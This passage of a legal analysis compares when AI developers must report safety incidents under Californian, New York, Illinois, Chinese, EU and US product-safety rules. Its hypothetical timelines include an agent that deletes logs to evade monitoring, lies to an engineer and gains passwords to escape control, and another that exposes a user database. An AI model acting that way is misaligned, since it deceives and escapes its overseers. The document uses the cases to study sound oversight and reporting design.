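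Another part of SB 53 limits how much large frontier developers can benefit from not looking for incidents. They must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they identify critical safety incidents. If a developer commits in its framework to having staff review every serious alert within a day and nobody does, it has violated the statute, whatever "discovering" means. However, the developer writes the framework itself, so the protection depends on what it commits to.

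The argument that "discovering" includes facts a developer should have known is reasonable but unproven. It is strongest where staff ignored a specific warning, much as the plaintiff in *Jolly* had a suspicion but waited. It is much weaker where the developer could have found the incident only by searching millions of ordinary conversations.

### The words New York and Illinois chose

New York's lawmakers specified in more detail what a developer must know for the deadline to start. As first passed, the RAISE Act gave a developer 72 hours from learning of a safety incident, or from learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had occurred, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes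 a description of the new reporting duty in which the 72 hours run from when a developer has "made or reached the determination" that a critical safety incident has occurred. If that had been the only trigger, a developer could have postponed the deadline by delaying its determination.

The amending bill kept both triggers. Under section 1422 of the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the Assembly's version, a developer must report within 72 hours of either a determination that an incident has occurred or learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that it has. Hochul signed the Senate's version, S 8828, on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls the amendment the act's final version and the 72 hours a marked departure from California.

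The earlier of the two deadlines is probably the correct one, and it is safer to follow. The "or" between the two triggers is ambiguous and might let a developer choose the later deadline, but then the reasonable-belief trigger would hardly ever matter, because developers would wait for their own determination.

Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief trigger. Under its SB 315, a developer has 72 hours to report after learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer reports to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier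 AI Safety Law* (2026) dates the developers' duties from 1 January 2028. These dates may differ because the law takes effect before the duties begin.

The reasonable-belief trigger depends on which facts the developer actually knew and what an outsider would conclude from them. The developer can't avoid the deadline by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion, but facts it never learned don't count, even if it was careless not to look for them. On that last point, New York and Illinois may be more lenient than California if a California court follows *Jolly*.

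### A developer with partial evidence

The wording matters most when a developer learns of an incident gradually. Suppose that in 2028, when all three laws should apply, a developer uses one of its own frontier models as a coding agent.

- On 28 May the agent deletes records of its own actions to avoid the developer's monitoring.
- On 1 June an automatic alert warns of missing records and possible tampering by the agent. Nobody opens it.
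- On 4 June an engineer reads the alert, questions the agent and gets a false answer.
- On 10 June the safety team establishes that this happened in ordinary work, outside any test, and that the agent had obtained passwords that would have let it run beyond the company's control. Assume that these facts are enough for a reasonable belief that catastrophic risk has materially increased.
- On 24 June a committee of lawyers and engineers formally concludes that this was a critical safety incident.

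The table shows the last day for the report on each reading, if nobody faces an imminent risk of death or injury.

| Law and reading | Count starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| California, as in the committee's synopsis (from the incident) | 28 May | 12 June |
| California, when a careful developer would have suspected | 1 June | 16 June |
| California, discovery of the event | 4 June | 19 June |
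| California, discovery of the facts that make it reportable | 10 June | 25 June |
| California, discovery that it meets the legal definition | 24 June | 9 July |
| New York, reasonable belief | 10 June | 13 June |
| New York, determination only | 24 June | 27 June |
| Illinois, reasonable belief | 10 June | 13 June |

If the developer meets the 13 June deadline in New York and Illinois, it can send California the same information that day and satisfy every deadline SB 53's enacted text could plausibly support. In practice, a developer covered by all three laws may never need to know exactly what "discovering" means, as long as it investigates promptly.

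Suppose instead that the safety team is busy and doesn't look into the engineer's findings until 10 July. If what the engineer knew on 4 June was too little for a reasonable belief, the report would be due by 13 July in New York and Illinois. In California, it would still be due by 16 June if a careful developer's suspicion counts, or by 19 June if discovery of the event is enough. So a 15-day deadline can fall before a 72-hour one if it starts earlier. But the engineer's evidence might already have been enough for a reasonable belief. The agent had deleted its records and lied about it, so a regulator could argue that a reasonable person would have suspected the rest.

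New York's act also makes it less risky to report before the evidence is complete. Section 1427 preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. SB 53 has no similar provision, but it exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so a journalist or a plaintiff's lawyer can't use that law to obtain the developer's first, uncertain account.

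### Penalties and enforcement

A large frontier developer that fails to report as required faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers have the same reporting duties and deadlines, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them. Late amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, far below the EU's maximum fine.

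Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. To show that a report was late, the Attorney General would have to prove when the developer discovered the incident, probably from alerts, internal messages and staff testimony. A single $1 million penalty may not justify a long dispute over the meaning of "discovering", which is undefined, so the first case about it is more likely to involve a developer that never reported.

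New York's maximum is also $1 million for a first violation, but it rises to $3 million for each later one. As in California, the penalties apply only to large frontier developers, and the Attorney General brings the case. New York has also given a new office in its Department of Financial Services the authority to make rules, so that office could clarify the reporting trigger before anyone litigates it.

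## What must Chinese operators report, and from what moment?

China has no law that specifically requires developers to report incidents involving frontier models. Developers there have duties that come from running networks, selling digital products or offering AI services to the public. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, contains an article on AI. The article sets out government policy and places no direct obligations on companies, according to JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide that a Beijing law firm wrote for Japan's trade promotion agency.

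The shortest deadlines are in the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, in force since 1 November 2025. The Measures specify who must report what, to whom and how fast. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) explains that they create no new substantive obligations. Those come from the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, so a company may still have to report an event that the Measures don't cover.

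### Harm to a network, whatever the cause

The Measures define a cybersecurity incident as an event that harms networks, information systems, or the data and business applications in them, and that negatively affects the country, society or the economy. The cause can be almost anything, including human error, a cyberattack, a software defect or a natural disaster.

An operator therefore doesn't need to know whether an AI model played a part. Suppose a hospital gives an AI agent access to its computers and then loses a large number of patient records. The hospital's data has been harmed whether an attacker manipulated the agent, the agent misread an instruction, or a technician deleted the records and blamed the agent. Under the EU and Californian rules, the developer's duty to report would depend on which of these happened.

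The opposite case is a medical chatbot that recommends the wrong dose and injures a patient while every server works normally. The Measures probably don't require a report, because the network and its data are unharmed. It seems a stretch to argue that a software defect has damaged a "business application" when the damage is to the patient.

The reporting form follows the same approach. JETRO reproduces a version based on the official online form. It offers nine types of incident to choose from, including malicious programs, cyberattacks, equipment failures and operations that broke the rules, and none is specific to AI.

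The Measures don't expressly limit the duty to an operator's own network, but the details requested on the form include the organisation and facility where the incident happened, which suggests that the drafters had incidents on that network in mind. A developer whose model runs inside another firm's service may have no incident of its own to report.

### Four levels of severity

A guide attached to the Measures sorts incidents into four levels: general, relatively large, major and particularly major. Latham & Watkins notes that an incident belongs at a level if it reaches any one of that level's thresholds. The table gives the thresholds most relevant to an AI company, taken from summaries by Latham & Watkins and Morgan Lewis.

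| Type of harm | Relatively large | Major | Particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of personal information | Over 1 million citizens | Over 10 million | Over 100 million |
| Direct economic loss | Over RMB 5 million (about $735,000) | Over RMB 20 million | Over RMB 100 million |
| Complete outage of critical information infrastructure | Over 10 minutes | Over 1 hour | Over 6 hours |
| Disruption of essential services such as water or electricity | Over 100,000 people | Over 1 million | Over 10 million |
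| Unlawful content that attackers place on an online platform | Over 10,000 views | Over 100,000 | Over 1 million |

(Morgan Lewis gives 10 million people as the threshold for a major disruption of essential services. This is probably a mistake, since the threshold for the next level up is also 10 million.)

The Chinese law firm Han Kun writes in *数据安全事件频发，企业如何防御？（下）* (2026) that companies are most likely to reach the thresholds for leaked records and economic loss. It advises them to work out in advance how much data they hold and how they will value losses, because they won't have time in an emergency. The threshold for unlawful content could also matter for a popular chatbot, because if hackers tampered with it, 10,000 people might see the results within minutes.

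### Does a general incident count?

Law firms disagree about whether operators must report "general" incidents, the lowest level. Latham & Watkins reads the time limits as applying regardless of severity, so an operator would technically have four hours to report even a general incident. Morgan Lewis reads the duty to report as starting at the "relatively large" level.

Morgan Lewis is probably right that operators must report only incidents in the three highest levels. In China Law Library's translation, section 4 requires operators to assess an incident against the guide and then report it if it belongs to one of those levels. Woo and Chen, JETRO, Han Kun and Clifford Chance's *China released the Administrative Measures on the Reporting of Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) all read the duty the same way. The view that general incidents must be reported too may come from section 2, which requires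 operators to report "any cybersecurity incidents under these procedures", but "under these procedures" refers back to the conditions in section 4. JETRO's version of the form includes a box for general incidents, but this is weak evidence of a duty to report them, since an operator might also tick the box in a voluntary report.

If Latham & Watkins is right, an operator must report once it knows that something has harmed its network and had some negative effect on the public interest. On the majority's reading, it must also estimate the scale first, and the evidence for that usually comes later.

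An operator can't safely ignore a small incident on either reading. Article 44 of the Cybersecurity Law requires operators to report leaks of personal information that have occurred or "may have occurred", as translated in *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The article sets no minimum number of victims and no deadline in hours, but a suspected leak is enough to start the duty.

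### Hours for operators, minutes for authorities

The time limit depends on the type of operator. The authorities that receive the reports must pass on incidents at the two highest levels within separate time limits.

| Operator | Reports to | Operator's limit | Authority's limit for passing it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical information infrastructure | The department that protects their sector, and the police | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
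| Central government bodies and their direct affiliates | Their own department's cyberspace office | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| All other operators | The provincial cyberspace authority | 4 hours | 1 hour |

Most AI developers are presumably in the last row. Latham & Watkins says the one-hour limit applies to a company if the authorities have notified it that it operates critical information infrastructure. In China Law Library's broader translation, the limit applies whenever an incident affects such infrastructure. A developer that runs software for a power company would therefore be wise to plan to report within one hour.

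Press reports and legal guides often confuse the two sets of limits. CADE's *China introduces strict one-hour deadline for reporting major cyber incidents* gives all network operators one hour, or 30 minutes for the most critical events. JETRO's table gives infrastructure operators 30 minutes for the two highest levels, although that limit applies to the authority. Stratfor's *China* (2025) says the limit ranges from one to four hours depending on severity, but it depends on the operator. The 2023 draft of the Measures, which set a general limit of one hour (Geopolitechs, *China's top cyber regulator is planning to request companies in China*), may have added to the confusion.

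Some industries have stricter rules. Han Kun gives the example of finance, where the central bank's measures can shorten the limit to one hour. An operator must also report suspected crimes to the police.

### Does the time run from occurrence or discovery?

Chinese legislation has separate words for an event occurring (发生, *fāshēng*) and someone discovering it (发现, *fāxiàn*), and the Cybersecurity Law uses both. Article 27, the general duty to report incidents, applies when incidents "occur", while Article 24, on security defects in products, applies when providers "discover" them.

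Descriptions of the 2025 Measures vary in the same way. In China Law Library's translation, the period runs from awareness, while Woo and Chen count the four hours from detection. Clifford Chance counts them from the incident's occurrence. Han Kun also uses 发生 ("occur") for the Chinese limit, although it uses 发现 ("discover") for the 72-hour limit in the EU's GDPR. A note on JETRO's version of the form mentions matters an operator can't determine within four hours of the incident's "occurrence".

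Some of this may just be loose wording, and awareness is the more plausible starting point. The Measures require an operator to assess the incident's level before reporting, which it can't do for an incident it hasn't noticed. Intruders often stay hidden for weeks, so if the four hours ran from the intrusion, many operators would miss the deadline before they knew of the incident. Latham & Watkins also favours awareness, and adds that this reading would be consistent with the regulator's earlier guidance.

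A regulator might still prefer to count the deadline from when an incident occurs, because that would push operators to detect intrusions faster. Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law already creates some of this pressure by requiring operators to monitor their networks, record incidents and keep the relevant logs for at least six months. An operator can therefore breach the law by failing to monitor, as it can under the EU's duty to keep track of incidents, and a regulator may be able to tell from the logs what the operator could have noticed.

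Suppose an AI company in Shanghai, which doesn't operate critical infrastructure, lets one of its own AI agents maintain its servers.

- On Monday at 02:00 the agent changes a setting that exposes a database of users, and strangers copy it.
- At 09:00 a security contractor's monitoring detects the downloads.
- At 13:00 the contractor tells the company.
- On Tuesday at 10:00 the company finishes counting and finds that the leak affects 1.4 million people.
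- On Friday its engineers trace the leak to the agent.

| Start of the four hours | Report due |
|---|---|
| The leak occurs | Monday, 06:00 |
| The contractor detects it | Monday, 13:00 |
| The company learns of it | Monday, 17:00 |
| The company knows that the leak is above the threshold | Tuesday, 14:00 |

The report is most likely due at 17:00 on Monday, while the company is still counting. The company could argue that it wasn't aware of a *reportable* incident until Tuesday, but the Measures appear to include the time for assessing severity in the four hours, and the form requires only an initial judgement of the level. If the company holds data on 20 million users and can't rule out a large leak, it would do better to report on Monday and correct the figure later. The agent's role in the leak doesn't affect this deadline, whereas the deadline under the EU's Code of Practice would run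 from when the company became aware of that role.

### What can wait until after the first report

Four hours is rarely enough to find the cause of an incident, and the Measures don't require it. If an operator can't determine the cause, the impact or the likely course of events in time, it can first report two sets of facts:

- the organisation's name and basic information about the affected system
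- the time, place, type and level of the incident, the harm so far, and the measures taken and their effect

The operator can add the rest later, including a preliminary analysis of the cause, clues about possible attackers and requests for help. The sources disagree about how long it has. China Law Library's translation gives 24 hours and JETRO gives 72 hours after the first report, while Latham & Watkins and Woo and Chen mention only a duty to supplement the report promptly. The 2023 draft required a full report within 24 hours, which may be where the 24-hour figure comes from. An operator that meets the 24-hour limit complies under any of these versions, unless it already has the information and delays reporting it.

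The operator must also report significant developments immediately. Within 30 days after it has dealt with the incident, it must send a full review of the cause, the damage, who was responsible and the lessons learned. The draft would have allowed only five working days for this review.

The first report must give the time of the incident's "initial detection or occurrence", in China Law Library's translation. An operator can therefore give only the time of occurrence and leave out when it became aware. JETRO's version of the form has no separate field for the time of discovery, and the EU and Californian lists have the same gap. The summary of events, which the form requires, is a good place to add that time.

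For foreign companies, the main difficulty may be internal approval. Han Kun describes multinationals whose Chinese staff notify headquarters and wait for permission to report. The Chinese deadline may pass while headquarters is still deciding whether the GDPR requires disclosure. The firm recommends authorising the local team to report in an emergency without waiting for permission. It also notes that operators often have to report while still dealing with the incident.

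### Contractors must pass on what they find

Section 5 of the Measures requires operators to use contracts or other means to make their security and maintenance suppliers report any incidents they detect. The suppliers must also help the operator file its own report. According to Woo and Chen, the requirement extends to suppliers of "other services", which might include a company that provides an AI model.

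The Measures require suppliers to notify the operator promptly but don't set a number of hours. In the Shanghai example, the contractor took four hours to pass on its warning. If the contractor's detection counted as the company's own, the deadline would have expired just as the company heard about the leak. Han Kun warns that a supplier's late notice can make the operator liable, and recommends contracts that prevent this. Latham & Watkins advises operators to ask for notice of suspected incidents as well as confirmed ones, which would give them more time to assess the evidence.

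### Security defects and unlawful content

Two other duties start when a company "discovers" a problem, even if no harm has happened yet. Under Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law, providers of network products and services that discover "security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks" must immediately take remedial measures and promptly inform users and the authorities. Two further rules add time limits. Latham & Watkins describes a 24-hour limit for risks that threaten national security or the public interest, in regulations that took effect on 1 January 2025. Han Kun mentions a two-day limit for reporting vulnerabilities in network products to the industry ministry's platform.

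Article 24 comes closest to a duty to report a dangerous model. A flaw that let one chatbot user read another's conversations would be a security defect in a network service, and the provider would have to report it even if nobody had exploited it. It is much less clear whether "other risks" includes a model's tendency to deceive its developer, which in California can amount to a critical safety incident. The phrase is broad enough to cover such a tendency, but the surrounding words concern conventional computer security.

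Under Article 14 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023, a provider that discovers unlawful content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities. A provider that discovers a user using the service for unlawful activity must take steps such as warning the user or suspending the account, keep records, and report the activity. The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

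Article 14 sets no deadline in hours and no minimum severity. Read literally, it would require a provider to report a single unlawful answer that reached one person. The duty again depends on the content's link to the service, so the provider has to report it whether or not a user tricked the model into producing it.

Article 49 of the Cybersecurity Law contains a similar duty for information that users publish. Neither Article 24 nor Article 49 defines "discover". Article 50 requires app stores to act against users' violations that they "know" about (知道, *zhīdào*). The different verb might mean that discovering something requires less certainty than knowing it, but the text doesn't explain the difference. Article 49 also requires operators to strengthen their management of what users publish, so an operator that chose not to look would have difficulty relying on its ignorance.

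Providers of human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, have had an additional set of rules to follow since 15 July 2026.

### Penalties and leniency

The 2025 Measures rely on other laws for their fines. Under Article 61 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, an operator that fails to report an incident faces a warning and possibly a fine of RMB 10,000 to 50,000. The maximum rises to RMB 500,000 if the operator refuses to correct the failure or if the failure harms cybersecurity. For exceptionally severe consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions, the maximum is RMB 10 million (about $1.5 million) for the company and RMB 1 million for each person directly responsible. Before the amendment, according to JETRO, authorities could fine an operator only if it refused to correct the failure or had caused harm.

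If the incident involves personal information, the fines can be much larger. Woo and Chen note that a breach of the Measures may also violate the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows fines of up to RMB 50 million or 5% of annual turnover. Under Article 69 of the Cybersecurity Law, the authorities can fine an operator up to RMB 10 million for failing to report unlawful content that users publish, and can also close the service.

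The Measures provide for heavier penalties if late, false or missing reports lead to serious harm. They also allow authorities to reduce or waive penalties for an operator that took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan, limited the damage and reported on time.

It may still have another defence. Article 73 of the Cybersecurity Law refers to the general rules on leniency in the Administrative Penalties Law. JETRO quotes one that bars penalties for a party with sufficient evidence that it was not at fault, unless another law provides otherwise. An operator that had monitored its network properly and still missed a well-hidden intrusion could use this defence even if the four hours ran from the intrusion, but one that ignored its own alerts probably couldn't. For penalties, whether the deadline runs from occurrence or discovery may therefore matter less than whether the operator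 can prove that it monitored its network properly.

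## How sure must a company be, and whose knowledge counts as the company's?

A company knows things only through its staff, contractors and records. A law that counts a deadline from the company's knowledge therefore leaves open how certain someone must be that an incident has happened, and whose certainty counts. New York and Illinois partly settle the required degree of certainty with a "reasonable belief" standard. The other AI laws specify neither the degree of certainty nor whose certainty counts.

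The EU's rules on data breaches and the US rules on medical devices and consumer products are older and cover these questions in more detail. None of them applies to a developer just because it trained a model, and a court could ignore them. But regulators who have to interpret "becomes aware" or "discovering" will probably look at them, because the same problem has come up under them for years (the consumer-product rules date from 1978).

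### Data breaches: a reasonable degree of certainty

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a company that controls personal data must report a breach to its national authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming "aware" of it. It need not report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone at risk. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), a company is aware once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. The board brings together the national authorities, so its reading carries weight in practice, though it doesn't bind the courts.

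A company that hears of a possible breach may investigate for a short period, during which it doesn't count as aware. In one of the EDPB's examples, a customer tells the company about an email from someone impersonating it, which contains real details of how the customer uses its service. The company becomes aware only when it investigates and finds an intruder in its network. If an outsider sends the company proof that he has received a customer's data by mistake, there is nothing to investigate, and the company is aware immediately.

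The guidelines don't say how many hours a "short" investigation may last. Tavares, a member of the public, told the EDPB in *Comments on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* that "aware" was a bit vague, and asked whether a company had to document when it became aware. The EDPB expects the investigation to begin as soon as possible and, except in unusual cases, to finish soon after the first alert. A company has to act on every initial alert. If it doesn't, and a breach turns out to have occurred, the authority can treat the inaction as a failure to notify.

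This approach would help with the EU's Code of Practice, where the deadline runs from awareness of the model's involvement. In the earlier example of the power outage, a software firm blamed the developer's model on 6 March, and the developer found support for the claim in its logs on 9 March. A short investigation could plausibly take three days, so the two-day deadline would run from 9 March. A developer that didn't check its logs until 25 March couldn't make the same argument. The analogy is fairly close, since the AI Act and the GDPR both use "aware" and "without undue delay". But a company investigating a data breach usually has the evidence on its own systems, whereas a developer may need a customer's help to find out what its model did.

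The 72 hours include the time a company takes to assess the risk to the people affected. JD Supra reads a separate set of EDPB guidelines the same way, and warns that a company probably can't gain time by finishing its risk assessment first. This supports reading SB 53 to mean that a developer discovers an incident when it knows the facts, even if its lawyers are still deciding whether the law requires a report.

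### Medical devices: any employee will do

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires much less evidence to start the deadline. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), a manufacturer becomes aware when an employee acquires information that "reasonably suggests" a reportable event. For ordinary reports, which are due within 30 calendar days, any employee's knowledge counts. If a surgeon tells a salesperson that a pump stopped during an operation and the patient died, the 30 days start then, even if the salesperson never tells head office.

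An opinion can be enough to start the deadline for reporting a medical device incident to the FDA. The agency's non-binding guidance, *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016), includes professional and scientific opinions that would lead to a reasonable conclusion that the device may have contributed to the incident. Under the GDPR, such an opinion would usually be a reason to investigate, and the 72-hour deadline would start later.

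In urgent cases, the FDA counts the knowledge of fewer people. eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, in which circumstances must I submit a 5-day report?* gives manufacturers five working days to report an event that requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The five days start when someone who supervises technical, scientific or regulatory staff, or whose job includes collecting or reporting such events, learns that action is needed. The FDA may have narrowed the group because judging whether a whole product line is dangerous takes more expertise than recognising a death. Hospitals must also report events, and for them only the knowledge of medical personnel counts.

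### Consumer products: what a careful firm would have known

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's rules (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019) cover products such as toys and power tools. A firm must report when it has information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product has a dangerous defect, breaks a safety rule or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury. It must not wait for certainty and should report if in doubt.

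The Commission treats the company as having the information once it reaches an employee who could reasonably be expected to understand its significance. A complaint that reaches an engineer who should have understood it therefore counts even if the engineer didn't, unlike one that reaches only a receptionist. Lawyers call this imputed knowledge because the law attributes an employee's knowledge to the company.

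The Commission also treats a firm as knowing what it would have learned if it had taken due care to check complaints, even if no one there actually knew it. Its rule on penalties similarly defines "knowing" to include the knowledge that a reasonable person would have had (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013).

Unlike the EDPB, the Commission specifies how long each step should take. Information should normally take no more than five days to reach the chief executive or the person responsible for reporting. An investigation should take no more than ten days, unless the firm can show that it needed longer. After ten days, the Commission assumes the firm has considered everything that a diligent investigation would have found. The firm must report within 24 hours of having enough information, even if it reaches that point on the second day of the investigation. Weekends and holidays don't count.

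If a technician receives a worrying complaint on Monday 3 August 2026, it should reach the responsible manager by 10 August. The firm then has ten working days, until 24 August, to investigate, and the report is due the next day. The rules don't make it entirely clear that a firm may add the two periods together. If the ten days start when the technician receives the complaint, the investigation ends on 17 August and the report is due on 18 August.

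| Regime | How sure the company must be | Whose knowledge counts | Time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Reasonably certain that a breach has compromised personal data | The company's, with no rule on which employee | 72 hours, after a short investigation |
| US medical devices | Has information that reasonably suggests a reportable event | Any employee's for ordinary reports, a narrower group's for urgent ones | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days |
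| US consumer products | Has information that reasonably supports the conclusion | An employee's who should understand it, plus what due care would reveal | 24 hours, after up to 10 working days of investigation |

Each regime gives the company time to investigate, either before or after the deadline starts. The FDA starts the deadline on weak evidence and allows 30 days, while the other two require better evidence to start it and then allow one to three days. Copying only the starting point or only the time limit for AI could cause serious problems. If a salesperson's knowledge started the Code's two-day limit for infrastructure, the developer might have to report before any engineer had heard of the problem. California's 15-day limit would leave more time to investigate after an early start.

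### Four situations at an AI developer

**An automated monitor flags a conversation that nobody reads.** Under the device rules, the deadline wouldn't start, because a program isn't an employee. Under the consumer-product rules, the deadline also starts when a person receives the information, but a regulator could use the due-care rule to count from the day a careful developer would have read the alert. The EDPB comes closest to addressing this case, suggesting that companies use log analysers to generate alerts and requiring them to act on those alerts. The alert wouldn't start the 72 hours, but a company that left it unread might still have failed to notify.

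These analogies are weaker when there are many alerts. Someone should read every credible warning that an intruder is copying the customer database. But a program that monitors millions of conversations might flag 10,000 a day, of which one reveals a serious incident, and the staff might have time to read only 500. A careful developer would rank the flags and start with the worst, so leaving a flag unread looks careless if it ranked third but not if it ranked nine-thousandth.

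Seniority doesn't matter under the device rules, so a junior engineer's knowledge of an odd log would count as the company's immediately if the log reasonably suggested a reportable event. One strange line probably wouldn't meet that test, but a log showing that an agent had used a hospital's password probably would if the engineer had also read that the hospital's systems failed that night.

The consumer-product test suits AI better here. Anyone can understand that a pump stopped and a patient died, but it takes some skill to see from a log that a model has evaded its controls. An engineer on the monitoring team should see it, while one who works on billing might not. The analogy is strong because both cases involve an employee who has the evidence and doesn't pass it on. But the five working days for passing information up the company are too long for the shortest AI deadlines, because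 they exceed the Code's entire limit for infrastructure, New York's 72 hours and China's four hours.

**An outside evaluator knows about the incident but hasn't told the company.** Under all three regimes, the deadline normally wouldn't have started yet. The device rules accept information "from any source", but the manufacturer still has to receive it or otherwise become aware of it, according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*. The consumer-product rules list reports from independent laboratories among the information a firm should study, which also assumes that the firm has them or would get them by taking due care.

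A closer parallel to the evaluator under the GDPR is the processor, a company that handles personal data on another's behalf. A processor must tell the controlling company about a breach without undue delay. The EDPB considers the controlling company aware once the processor has told it, because the company uses the processor to achieve its own purposes. That reasoning fits an independent evaluator poorly, since its job may be to criticise the developer, so there is even less reason to treat the evaluator's knowledge as the developer's. However, an evaluator, unlike a processor, may have no duty to tell the developer what it knows.

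The answer could change if the evaluator works much like an employee. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Anthropic says they would have access comparable to an employee's, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The standards for what these evaluators report are still unsettled. If a developer hired one to look for incidents on its behalf, a regulator could fairly argue that the evaluator's knowledge counts as the developer's. The FDA already expects manufacturers to define the roles of contractors who review complaints for them. A developer could avoid much of the argument by contractually requiring evaluators to tell it about any suspected incident within a day.

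**The evidence is in stored transcripts.** Under the device rules, having information on file doesn't start a manufacturer's deadline. The FDA treats information in the manufacturer's possession as "reasonably known" to it only when deciding what the report must contain. Trend analysis can reveal the need for an urgent report, but the deadline doesn't start until an employee learns of the result.

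The consumer-product rules would count the transcripts as part of the developer's knowledge once something gave it a reason to read them. If a hospital complained on 3 August and the transcripts would have confirmed the complaint, the developer would have to act as though it had read them by 17 August, or by 24 August if the complaint took a week to reach the right person. The analogy is weak before a complaint, because a toaster manufacturer has no record of each time a customer uses its product, so nobody has had to decide whether it should have read such records. Privacy is also a reason not to want a developer's staff to read everyone's conversations.

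A developer can now have a model search old transcripts for signs of an incident without anyone reading most of them. As these searches get cheaper, it becomes harder to claim that a careful developer wouldn't have run one. A due-care test would therefore require more of developers each year, even if its wording stayed the same.

### Does a deadline based on knowledge reward a company for looking less?

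If only actual knowledge starts the deadline, a developer that monitors carefully will have to report the incidents it finds and will sometimes pay penalties for reporting late, while one that barely monitors will owe almost nothing. Few companies would switch off monitoring to avoid reports, since they also use it to catch bugs and abusive users. The temptation to avoid finding out is more likely to arise after a vague alert, when someone has to decide whether to spend a week investigating or close the ticket.

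One reply is to require monitoring separately. The EDPB reads the GDPR as obliging a company to ensure it becomes aware of breaches in good time. If a company fails to report a breach because its security measures were too weak to reveal it, the authority can sanction both the weak security and the failure to report. The EU's duty to keep track of serious incidents and China's duty to monitor networks work in a similar way. In the United States, six AI companies have voluntarily promised to monitor their models during training and deployment, and to have an outside party assess how well they do so (summarised in the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

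An inspector can check whether a developer is meeting a monitoring duty without waiting for an incident to come to light. But it is hard to decide how much monitoring is enough, because a developer can run a monitor all day that almost never raises an alert.

Constructive knowledge deals more directly with the incentive not to look, because it removes the benefit of ignorance. But it only works if the incident becomes known some other way. Suppose a law fines a developer $1 million for each missed report, and ten reportable incidents a year would go unnoticed without monitoring that costs $2 million a year. If only actual knowledge counts, a developer that doesn't monitor pays nothing. If constructive knowledge counts and outsiders expose one incident in ten, the expected fine is $1 million a year, which is still less than the cost of monitoring. Outsiders would have to expose more than two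 in ten before monitoring cost less than the expected fines. With a fine of $10 million, the maximum in an earlier version of SB 53, that threshold would fall to one in fifty.

These invented figures leave out lawsuits, lost customers and the developer's own wish not to hurt anyone, all of which favour monitoring. But they do suggest that a $1 million maximum gives constructive knowledge little force on its own. Hindsight is also a problem, because after a disaster an ambiguous log can look like an obvious warning, and a regulator may forget how many similar logs meant nothing. California's courts could reach the same result through their discovery rule, and they would face the same hindsight problem.

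A lawmaker could instead add a limit counted from the event, for example 15 days from discovery but never more than 90 days from the harm. None of the three older regimes has one. It would be unfair to punish a company for not reporting something it couldn't have known about, so the limit would need an exception for a developer that can show it monitored properly. The main effect would be that an attorney general would only need to prove when the harm happened, and the developer would have to explain why it hadn't noticed. This would work well for a death or a power outage, which has a date, but badly for a model that has been deceiving its developer, because outsiders may not know when the deception began.

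Lawmakers can also give companies less reason to avoid learning about incidents. A firm that reports to the Consumer Product Safety Commission doesn't have to admit that its product is defective and may deny it in its report. The Commission's staff also look favourably on prompt reporting when they consider the firm's plan to fix the problem. The GDPR lets a company send information in phases, and a company that misses the 72-hour deadline can still report and give its reasons. Protections like these help with the engineer who is wondering whether to close the ticket, but not with a developer that has no monitoring and therefore nothing to report.

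A duty to monitor seems the most useful of these replies, because the others depend on an incident becoming known. It would work best with constructive knowledge limited to specific warnings that the company received and ignored. That would cover the serious alert and the hospital's complaint without making a developer responsible for everything in its archive.

Whichever rule applies, the authority needs to know what the company knew and when. The Consumer Product Safety Commission asks when a company became aware, but the EU, Californian and Chinese lists of report contents omit this. A firm's full report to the Commission must say how and when it obtained the information, attach or summarise any complaints, and give a chronological account starting with the first information it received. An AI regulator could easily copy these requirements, which would make it much harder for a company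 to hide that it had ignored an alert.

### The cost of reporting on thin evidence

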